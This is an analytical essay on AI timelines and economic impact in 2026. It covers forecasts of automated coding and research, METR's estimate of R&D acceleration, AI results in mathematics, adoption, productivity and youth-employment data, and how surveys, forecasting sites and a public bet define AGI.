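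Forecasts of these dates have moved a lot. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, the three forecasters' medians were November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). Lifland, whose median was the latest, gave a 10% chance to dates after 2070.

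Their simplest method is to extrapolate how much AI speeds up coding. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making engineers twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus one) doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. Going from a gain of 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. Estimates of the current speed-up vary widely: METR had measured 1.04 to 1.2 times in a study it thought was biased downward, while Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 times in a survey. Starting from 1.2 gives May 2029, and starting from 4 gives September 2027. The date therefore depends less on today's speed-up than one might expect, but it depends entirely on the trend continuing.

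In November, the group moved its forecast dates much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected the Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

Even if they are right, AI would move quickly past half coverage only on some lists of tasks. If Epoch AI's labels are right, software alone can't cover half the tasks in O*NET. AI would need robots to pass the halfway mark there, and might then stay near it for years while factories built enough of them. On a list of purely cognitive tasks, software that beat the top experts would already be close to 100%.

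### Weak links in research

Research, like the wider economy, has essential tasks that limit the rest. Jones points out that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. AI researchers also need computing power. If a trial run takes two weeks, a researcher who thinks a thousand times faster still waits two weeks for the result.

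If labour and computing power each account for half the cost of finding better algorithms, and AI makes labour unlimited while computing power stays fixed, the limits are the same as for automating half of GDP. Algorithms can improve at most twice as fast as before if the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5, and at most 1.35 times as fast if it is 0.3. With an elasticity of 1 there is no limit, but each doubling of speed takes four times as much labour.

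The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had access to Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had before October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by any factor from 1.3 to 3. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of this acceleration, and Lifland and colleagues infer from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7.

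*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Models improve through better algorithms and through more computing power for training. If the two used to contribute equally and only the algorithms speed up, the algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total, though Cotra allows for a range of two to three. With an elasticity of 1 between labour and computing power for experiments, this takes four to nine times as much research labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she suggests around ten times as much, which is close to the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff report informally.

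If the elasticity were lower, at 0.5, even unlimited labour would only double the pace of algorithmic progress, and total progress would be at most 1.5 times as fast. AI would already have provided nearly all the acceleration it could. METR's estimates are too uncertain to rule this out, but a further rise to three or four times the old pace would rule it out, unless the rise came from more computing power. AI might also get around the limit by choosing better experiments, so that researchers needed fewer.

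Outsiders can't examine the evidence on this point. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic also redacted most of the other evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR noted that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

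OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. People still set priorities and judge which results to pursue, and OpenAI expects bottlenecks to keep overall progress from rising as fast as its measures of coding and experiments.

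In October, agents completed 46% of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, twice the share in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. If a project needed one task of each of these two types and the outcomes were independent, agents would finish it alone about 20% of the time.

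Naam thinks real-world data of this sort contradict forecasts of imminent superintelligence. By his calculation, the original *AI 2027* scenario implied that AI could handle research tasks more than 100 times as long as those it handles reliably inside OpenAI and Google. His comparison is a good reason to distrust forecasts based on time horizons alone, but it doesn't refute METR's estimate for Anthropic, which is based on how fast models improved at a different company. Naam himself lists the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead as one of the replies to his article.

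Choosing what to work on may be the hardest part to automate. In METR's November tests, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat skilled humans at coding and optimisation. But the models failed to design useful evaluations and, as Newsroom America reports, did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models by rewarding success, which is difficult when nobody can tell for years whether a research direction was good. METR had only a few tasks that call for judgement, which Faisal notes makes it hard to predict how quickly models will improve at them.

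Even so, relying on people to choose problems might not slow research much. If choosing problems takes a tenth of researchers' time and AI does everything else instantly, research can still go ten times as fast. The limit matters more if every step needs human judgement, so that a person has to look at each result before the next experiment.

### From mathematics to the laboratory

AI's effect on research is clearest in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months. Mathematicians resolved fewer than that from 1992 to 2025, with at most four in any one year. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Counterexamples, which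 are often easier to find than general proofs, made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

A model can transform a field while failing at most of what it tries. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examined the hundreds of manuscripts that OpenAI released in October. The model attempted about 4,000 problems and produced results on 372, or 9%. OpenAI counted 63% of those results as full solutions, or about 6% of all the problems. A test that reported only the share of problems solved would have given the model a very low score, even though it transformed the field that week.

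The low success rate was tolerable because attempts were cheap and many proofs were easy to check. Leech and colleagues roughly estimate the computing cost of each result at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, including them raises the average to about $1,100 to $11,000 per result. For 42% of the results, OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A person still has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem, but that takes far less work than checking a long proof by hand.

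These results haven't changed much outside mathematics. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knows of no direct practical use for any of the 372. One is a faster method for the Fourier transform, a basic tool for processing signals, but the improvement is so slight that he doesn't expect anyone to deploy it soon. He has no doubt that some of the ideas will prove useful once mathematicians understand them. Understanding and applying the ideas is therefore the next weak link, unless AI does that work too.

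It is uncertain how far the success will extend to other sciences. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Both fields suit reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct answers, because a computer can check the answers automatically. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much where checking is harder.

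Laboratory scientists can check their ideas too, but an experiment may take months and be expensive. If each attempt at a new material cost $100,000 and 9% succeeded, as in OpenAI's mathematics run, each success would cost more than $1 million. Faster thinking would also help less. If a project took one month of planning and 11 months of experiments, AI that planned instantly would make it only about 9% faster. AI that also chose experiments well enough to halve their number would make it more than twice as fast. The success in mathematics is therefore only weak evidence about laboratory science, where the gain depends mostly on how well AI can predict which experiments are worth doing.

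AI research falls between these cases. Large training runs are slow and expensive, but the experiments run on computers, and researchers can often score the results automatically. This is a reason to expect AI to automate AI research before most other sciences. If it does, the research route could begin some time before AI meets Karnofsky's condition on science, which requires AI to be able to do everything human scientists would do to develop a transformative technology.

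### One broken link can be enough for harm

AI may need to master fewer tasks to cause harm than to bring benefits. Weak links slow the benefits of AI, but Jones argues that they may speed up the risks, since damaging a single link can do great harm. In his example, an AI system is superhuman only at software engineering, but someone could misuse it to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

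For example, suppose an economy has ten equally important tasks, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between them. If AI makes one task infinitely productive, total output rises by 11%. If someone uses AI to cut the output of that task by 90%, total output falls by 47%.

Jones also estimates how much avoiding a catastrophe is worth. At $10 million per life, he calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual US GDP per person. If the risk is spread over two decades, this would justify spending about 5% of GDP a year to remove it. He acknowledges that the calculation ignores how effective the spending would be.

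Attackers face weak links too, because causing great harm usually takes a series of steps, and AI that helps with one may make little difference to someone who can't do the others. An attack on computer systems is more worrying, since software could in principle carry out every step. Defenders can use the same AI to find and repair weaknesses first, and an economy can limit the damage with backups, stockpiles and alternative suppliers. The example with ten tasks leaves this out, so it is a better guide to the first days after an attack than to the following years.

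A system could therefore be very dangerous without being transformative in Karnofsky's sense. His definition includes harmful changes, but few disasters would be big enough to qualify. On Muehlhauser's charts, even the Black Death caused a much smaller change than the industrial revolution. A narrow AI system that caused a financial collapse would not qualify if the world recovered in ten years. Vast, permanent damage would qualify, such as human extinction or people losing control of their future for good.

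The financial collapse would be worth preventing whether or not the system was transformative. A government that relied on task coverage as a warning sign could miss the danger, because the system might beat humans at well under 1% of all tasks. The government would have to test for the abilities that could cause the harm.

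## What the use of AI has changed so far

AI models that beat humans at many tasks are already in wide use, so the economy of 2026 provides some evidence of what a system that beats humans at half of all tasks might do. The evidence is limited because nobody knows at what share of tasks current models beat humans, and because most of the statistics describe the first eight months of the year, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

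### How widely people use AI

Surveys give very different figures for the use of AI at work because they count different things. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives the share of US businesses that use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, also weights each firm by its number of employees. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the bureau's figures with a survey of individuals. The polling company Gallup asks employees how often they use AI at work.

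| What the survey counts | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US firms that use AI | December 2025 to May 2026 | 17–20% |
| US firms that use AI, weighted by employment | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| People who use generative AI for work | November 2025 | 41% |
| Employees who use AI at least a few times a year | August 2026 | 53% |
| Employees who use AI at least a few times a week | August 2026 | 32% |
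| Employees who use AI daily | August 2026 | 16% |

In the first row, a shop with five employees counts as much as a bank with 50,000, and large firms use AI much more than small ones. Employees may also use a chatbot at work without the firm reporting that it has adopted AI.

AI adoption is rising gradually. TechInformed reports that just over 21% of US businesses used AI in the second quarter of 2026, and in December Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* put the share at one in four. Comparisons with earlier years are less reliable because the Census Bureau used to ask only about AI in "producing goods or services" and widened the question to any business function in November 2025 (Federal Reserve, 2026).

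These surveys don't show whether AI does work that a person would otherwise have done. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) comes closer. It surveyed 1,106 employed US adults about ten work tasks. Among people who do each task, the share using AI ranged from 25%, for keeping records, to 57%. One in five respondents said that AI now handled at least one task they used to hand to a coworker or contractor.

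However, a single task is enough to be counted in the 20%, so someone who used to ask a colleague to proofread a page now and then counts as much as someone who used to hire a translator every week. The figure is good evidence that AI replaces some human work, but it doesn't show how many hours or jobs are involved.

### Output and productivity

So far, AI's clearest effect on output has come from building it rather than using it. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman used the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to estimate that building and equipping data centres had raised GDP by about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. Spending on data centres was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but imported equipment accounted for about 1 percentage point of that, and imports don't add to US GDP. Including the stock market boom that came with the construction, the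 estimated gain was about 0.6%.

Building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody ever finds a good use for it. The spending is therefore better evidence of what investors expect from AI than of what AI can do. They expect a lot. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* describes a projection that the build-out will cost $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, which would be larger, relative to the economy, than the booms in railways, highways and telecommunications.

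Furman's estimates leave out any productivity gain from the use of AI. He thinks there has been a small gain, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". The Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, finding that the recent rise in US productivity growth probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, is more sceptical. It argues that the apparent technology boom disappears after adjusting for working hours and for how intensively firms use their workers and equipment.

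Workers are much more positive. In May 2026, 65% of employees at organisations that had introduced AI told Gallup that it had helped their productivity. About a third of recent users said they had completed tasks one to two hours faster (Stepler, 2026, *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week*).

These reports are compatible with small total time savings. Suppose that 32% of employees use AI in a given week, that a third of them save an hour and a half, and that everyone works 40 hours. That third would save about 0.4% of all working time. Other users save time too, so the full figure is higher, but it would have to be many times higher to show up clearly in national statistics. The time saved also raises output only if it goes into something useful. If an analyst finishes a report two hours early and then waits a week for a manager to approve it, the firm produces no more than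 before.

### Profits and revenue

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) found a similar gap between individuals and organisations. Eight in ten respondents said AI had made them personally more productive. But only 37% saw any effect on their organisation's operating profit, about the same as a year earlier, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. Fortune (2026) reports that the survey covered 1,719 people and that 44% said their organisations were scaling up AI across the whole enterprise.

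AI could be making firms more productive even if their profits are flat. If every firm in an industry cuts its costs by 5%, competition may force them all to lower their prices, and customers get the benefit. There is little sign of this in France, however. Genre and Parpais report on a survey of some 7,000 French firms in early 2026. Two thirds of those with at least 20 employees used generative AI. The firms expected larger productivity gains over the next three years but no significant fall in their selling prices.

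Firms have also overestimated how soon AI would let them employ fewer people. In McKinsey's survey a year earlier, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their workforce, but IDM reports that only 14% of respondents at organisations using AI said this had happened. The share expecting cuts over the coming year has still risen to 39%.

The companies that sell AI have grown much faster than their customers' profits. Carollo and colleagues found that these companies already account for a noticeable part of the US software industry's output. At the end of November 2026, OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion, according to The Wall Street Journal, though it had barely changed in two months. That is very large for such a young company but equal to only about 0.15% of US GDP, and some of it comes from customers abroad. Revenue tends to understate AI's benefits, since people rarely buy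 something unless it is worth more to them than it costs. Still, $50 billion is small compared with the $840 billion a year that goes into data centres and their equipment, according to Furman.

### Jobs for young workers

If AI were replacing many people, we might expect to see it first among beginners, who often do the routine parts of a job. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, looked for this in the payroll records of millions of US workers. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compared the two most exposed groups with the other three.

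Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the occupations more exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. For every 100 young workers at the start, there were 89 at the end in the more exposed occupations and 110 in the less exposed ones, which is the 19% gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues report. Almost half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs.

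Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and there was no sign of job losses across the whole economy. The gap came mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, and it was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them. Young workers lost ground in jobs that rely on knowledge found in textbooks and written procedures, while employment of experienced workers grew in jobs that rely on knowledge gained through practice. This is consistent with language models being trained mostly on text.

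Critics have offered other explanations, including interest rates, excessive hiring by technology firms during the pandemic, and remote work (Fortune, 2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap remained when they excluded technology firms and controlled for interest rates and remote work. But it shrank when they controlled for education, and it is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. Some of the differences also began before generative AI was widely used. The researchers present their results as descriptive and do not claim to have shown that AI is the cause.

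French evidence is similar. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026) that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since late 2022. But fewer contracts were ending as well, and the change in total employment at firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from the change at other firms.

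Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. It used labour force surveys from 2006 to 2026 and classified jobs by whether AI was more likely to help workers or to substitute for them. CityNews Toronto's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) reports the agency's hiring rates for workers aged 15 to 29. The rate fell from 4% before ChatGPT to 3.3% in 2026 in jobs with low exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in jobs where AI could more easily substitute for people. If AI were the main cause of weak youth hiring, the rate should have fallen more in the second group.

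Hiring in coding-intensive jobs did fall more sharply, from 2.5% to 1.9%. But it had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021, so firms may have been correcting for hiring too many people. More worryingly, the Bank of Canada found that unemployed workers in highly exposed occupations have had increasing difficulty finding jobs compared with those in less exposed ones, although employed workers in highly exposed occupations are no more likely to lose or leave their jobs. The Bank measures this change from 2019, so some of it may be unrelated to generative AI.

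Differences in method explain part of the disagreement. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent US graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, compared with either older graduates or young people without degrees. This could be because a graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a café reduces employment in an exposed occupation but isn't counted as unemployed. The Canadian age group also starts at 15, so it includes many teenagers with casual jobs in shops and restaurants.

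Together, the studies make it fairly likely that AI has reduced hiring of young people in some occupations, though they don't establish by how much. They don't support the idea that AI has already replaced a large share of the workforce. Richardson reports in *Canaries Dashboard* that even in highly exposed occupations, US employment was 0.1% higher in July 2026 than a year earlier, compared with growth of 1.1% in the least exposed ones.

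### The case of radiology

Radiology has had longer to adjust to AI than most professions. In 2017, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues at Stanford published *CheXNet*, a program that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays better than the average of four radiologists. Many programs for other scans and diseases followed. Yet demand for radiologists has grown, as Jones noted. In 2025, Deena Mousa reported in Works in Progress magazine that US training programmes had offered a record 1,208 places that year and that radiologists' average pay had reached $520,000.

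Mousa cites a study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. If AI halved that time, each radiologist could handle about 22% more patients, so a hospital would still need as many radiologists if its patient numbers rose by the same amount. Faster and cheaper reading can itself increase demand, because doctors order more scans when the results come back sooner.

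Many of the programs also detect only one or a few conditions, while a radiologist has to notice whatever is wrong. A program that beats specialists at finding pneumonia may miss a broken rib in the same image. Regulators and insurers also give hospitals reasons to keep a doctor responsible for the result.

Radiology shows that AI can beat specialists at a central task without demand for them falling. Demand might have grown even faster without AI, since an ageing population needs more scans. Radiologists' jobs also might not survive a system that could read every kind of scan, advise other doctors and take legal responsibility for mistakes.

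### Why the totals are still small

The simplest explanation for AI's modest effects is that it still can't do enough tasks. Models fail most freelance projects, and Epoch AI's staff would have rejected or revised all the work they tested. On this view, firms have mostly been right not to reorganise around AI, and the economic effects should follow improvements in the models fairly closely. If newer models can finish whole projects, profits and productivity should rise within a few years, starting with computer work. If models passed the tests they now fail and productivity still hadn't risen by 2030, this explanation would no longer be a good one.

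Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, put more weight on slow adoption. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish improving AI methods from developing useful products and from getting those products adopted across society. Methods can improve in months, but organisations usually need much longer to change their routines, retrain people and settle who is liable for errors. Narayanan and Kapoor also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they don't use "normal" to mean unimportant.

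Their main precedent is electrification, as described by the economic historian Paul David. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in US factories. Their share passed half only around 1920. Many early adopters replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that drove the machines, which saved little. The large gains came when factories gave each machine its own motor. Machines no longer had to stand near a central shaft, so managers could arrange them in the order of the work. Manufacturing productivity then rose rapidly in the 1920s.

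Some of the evidence from 2026 fits this account well. Only 16% of employees use AI daily, and Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* finds the benefits mostly in individual tasks, much as a new motor on an old shaft improved one part of a factory. IDM quotes a McKinsey partner who thinks the limit is increasingly organisations' ability to absorb change. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, AI use should rise gradually over the next few years and add a little to productivity growth, even if the models improve dramatically, and the largest gains may come in the 2030s or later. Firms founded around AI should do better than old ones that add it to their existing routines.

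Electricity is an imperfect precedent for AI. A factory owner had to buy motors and often put up a new building, while an office worker can start using a better model on the day it comes out. AI may also help with the reorganisation, by rewriting old software or training staff, which electric motors could not do. But if AI does follow electricity's path, it will not be transformative in Karnofsky's sense, because electrification changed the world much less than the industrial revolution did.

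GDP may also miss some of the change. RAND points out that it largely overlooks the value of free services, including chatbots, and that statisticians struggle to account for improvements in quality. If a free chatbot clearly explains a diagnosis, the patient is better off, but GDP stays the same, or may fall if the patient would otherwise have paid for a second appointment. A mathematical proof adds almost nothing to GDP in the year a model finds it, whatever it makes possible later. Firms that spend months retraining staff and redesigning their work are also building something valuable, but the national accounts mostly record the cost.

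But the value GDP misses would have to be enormous to hide an industrial revolution. If each of the roughly 270 million adults in the United States received $100 a month in benefits that GDP ignores, that would add up to about $324 billion a year, or 1% of GDP. Unmeasured output also can't explain the employment figures, because statisticians count jobs directly. If mismeasurement were the main explanation, GDP growth would stay ordinary over the next few years while other measures, such as health, free time and what people would pay to keep using AI, improved noticeably.

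Low coverage and slow adoption are the more important explanations, and they are hard to separate, since firms have less reason to reorganise around a system that can't do many of their tasks. The best evidence would come from organisations that have adopted AI thoroughly, such as Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. This suggests that slow adoption is holding back gains elsewhere, but software is also the field where AI is strongest. A hospital or a construction company that reorganised just as thoroughly would be a better test. If it gained little, the tasks that AI still can't do would be a more likely explanation than slow adoption.

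## Where forecasters, bettors and contracts draw the line

Some people have to decide what counts as AGI before they know how AI will change the world. Survey organisers need a definition to give respondents, bettors need a rule for who pays, and two companies that share revenue until AGI arrives need a way to tell when it has. A system that beats humans at half of all tasks would fail most of the thresholds they chose, though sometimes for reasons that have little to do with the share of tasks.

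### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016 about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It tells respondents to ignore work for which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to think about what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. A system that beats humans at half of all tasks is nowhere near this threshold, and one that beats them at 99% would also fall short.

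A second question is about the full automation of labour, which means that machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. A system that did half of the tasks in every occupation would fully automate none of them, and one that did every task in half of the occupations would automate only that half, so neither would meet the definition.

In every survey, researchers' forecasts for when machines could do every task and every job were decades apart, even though a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. The dates below are those by which they gave each milestone a 50% chance. The 2016 figure for labour comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), and most of the rest come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024).

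| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. Before the question about all occupations, respondents were asked when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may have made them more cautious. Some may also have assumed that firms would have to adopt the machines, despite the instruction to ignore adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, contains the same misreading, describing full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

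Even the format of the answer made a large difference. In 2023, half of the respondents gave the year by which they thought a milestone had a given probability of being reached, and the other half gave the probability of reaching it by a given year. For machines that can do every task, the first group's 50% date was 17 years away and the second group's was 34. A gap of a decade or two between different surveys may therefore come from how the question was asked rather than from a disagreement about AI.

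The researchers also misjudged which tasks AI would be able to do first. In 2023 they expected AI to be able to wire a new house in 17 years, prove theorems publishable in a top mathematics journal in 22, and solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in 27. When Grace and colleagues asked them to name a job that would be among the last to be automated, they most often named jobs in computing and mathematics, where the AI of 2026 is strongest. If they had pictured a system that beat humans at half of all tasks, they would probably have been wrong about which tasks those were.

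The next survey was no more accurate on this point. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports results from 2024 and describes advanced AI as coming "sooner than we thought". But the median respondent that December still didn't expect AI to solve a Millennium-type problem until about 2054, as Todd (2026) notes in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Less than two years after the survey, an Anthropic researcher and Claude models resolved the Riemann hypothesis, which is on the Millennium list.

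### A share of tasks

For *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee asked attendees at three AI conferences in 2018 what share of the tasks people are paid for machines could do. The median answers were 21.5% at the time, 40% in five years and 60% in ten. A straight line between the last two figures reaches 50% around the beginning of 2026. Respondents gave even odds that the share would reach 90% in 25 years and 99% in 50.

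So the median respondent expected machines to be able to do half of all paid tasks by about now. We can't tell whether this was right, because nobody has measured what share machines can do. Respondents at a conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates, with more confidence, than those at the two general machine-learning conferences.

The most detailed recent definition comes from a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with an unusually good record of predicting events. For Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the panel answered questions in April and May about a system that is commercially available and

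- outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job;
- costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

A system that does half of the work in every office job would not meet this definition. But one whose wins are nearly all in non-physical work could, if it beats top professionals and not just ordinary ones. If Epoch AI is right that people could do 34% of O*NET tasks remotely, and those are the non-physical ones, then 90% of them is about 31% of all tasks. A system could therefore be AGI by this definition while beating humans at less than a third of all tasks. It could also be too expensive for most employers, who would have little reason to pay five times a salary for somewhat better work.

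The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they do, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, and the superforecasters' median is 2047. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century moves the experts' date for even odds to roughly 2057.

The same panel forecast how important AI will be by 2040, using a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture; and Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. On average, experts gave a 35% chance to Level 8, 24% to Level 9 and 11% to Level 10. Levels 9 and 10 are the closest match to Karnofsky's idea of transformative AI, and their combined chance is 35%. But the chance of AGI by 2040 is only 20%, since the chance this century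 is 80% and a quarter of that falls before 2040.

The experts appear to think AI is more likely to be transformative by 2040 than to be AGI by then. That would fit the view that a system can change the world despite large gaps in its abilities. The comparison is rough because one figure is an average and the other comes from medians, and because a majority of the panel might be slow to agree that AGI had arrived.

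Some forecasters predict AGI without defining it. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026*, published in October, ends its list of nine predictions with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone will score it. Benaich grades his own predictions every year, and counts a prediction with several conditions as right only if all of them are met. By that standard, two of the previous year's ten were right, five partly right and three wrong. "AGI 2027" has no conditions to check. If Greg Brockman's opinion of GPT-6 Astra is enough, the prediction came true a month before the report appeared. Under the panel's definition, the median expert expects AGI more than 20 years later than Benaich does.

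### Passing every test

On the forecasting site Metaculus, about 1,800 people have predicted when the first general AI system will appear. Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, set the question. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy on a rival site, uses the same criteria: a single, unified system must pass all of the tests. One is a two-hour conversation, with images and audio as well as text, in which judges try to tell the system from a person. The others are

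- a score of at least 75% in every subject of MMLU, the test of general knowledge, and 90% on average;
- 90% accuracy on programming problems of the kind employers use in job interviews;
- assembling a complicated model car from written instructions, with suitable robot hardware.

To count as general AI on Metaculus, a model must pass every test, so one that can prove the Riemann hypothesis but can't put together a toy car doesn't qualify. The forecast date therefore depends heavily on when people expect AI to pass the hardest test, which may well be the one for robots. In autumn 2025 the estimate was October 2033. By mid-March 2026, according to a copy kept by Longterm Wiki, it was September 2032. Metaculus also has a question about "weakly general" AI, with easier tests and no robot, for which the estimate was August 2027.

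### Eight tasks out of ten

Gary Marcus, a critic of claims about generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed on a less strict rule. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, dated December 30, 2024, lists ten tasks and sets out their bet on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of them by the end of 2027.

| Whose ability the tasks call for | Tasks |
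|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and answer questions about it; do much the same for a new novel; write engaging short biographies and obituaries without invented facts; learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
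| The most proficient people | Write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize; write screenplays worthy of an Oscar; make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize; turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

The bettors left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the bet wouldn't depend on robots. A bundle of ten narrow programs wouldn't count, but developers may adapt a single system to each task at a reasonable cost, which the bettors suggest is $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks. A panel of judges will decide the bet and may take months.

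Both men agree that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, but they don't say that fewer would be evidence against it. That would be an odd claim, since hardly anyone could write prize-winning novels and screenplays and make a Nobel-level discovery. If a system did only the other seven tasks, even perfectly, Brundage would lose the bet, although the system would be more versatile than any person alive.

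For a system that beats humans at half of all tasks, it makes almost no difference whether we apply the bet or the Metaculus question, although the bet looks much more lenient. This assumes that the tests are drawn at random from all human tasks and that the system passes exactly those at which it beats people.

| Task coverage | Chance of passing four tests out of four | Chance of passing at least eight out of ten |
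|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 5% |
| 80% | 41% | 68% |
| 90% | 66% | 93% |

Real tests aren't random, and a system that fails one writing task is likely to fail others. Still, allowing two failures matters mainly for systems that can already do most things.

Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice if he loses, and Marcus will give $2,000 if Brundage wins. At those odds, Brundage would need a 91% chance of winning to break even. Early in the bet, 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance. Marcus also predicted, according to *2025 in AI predictions*, that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025.

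The bet has a little over a year to go. AI has made a lot of progress on at least two of the tasks. GPT-6 Astra learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer moves than most people who finished them, although those games are much simpler than most commercial ones. OpenAI also supplied complete computer-checkable proofs for 42% of its October results in mathematics, but the bet requires a system to convert 20 out of 20 papers from different fields into such proofs. The judges will also have to decide whether a great mathematical proof counts as a Nobel-level discovery, since there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics. If they say no, and AI can't yet write great books or screenplays, AI already fails more tasks than Brundage's side of the bet allows.

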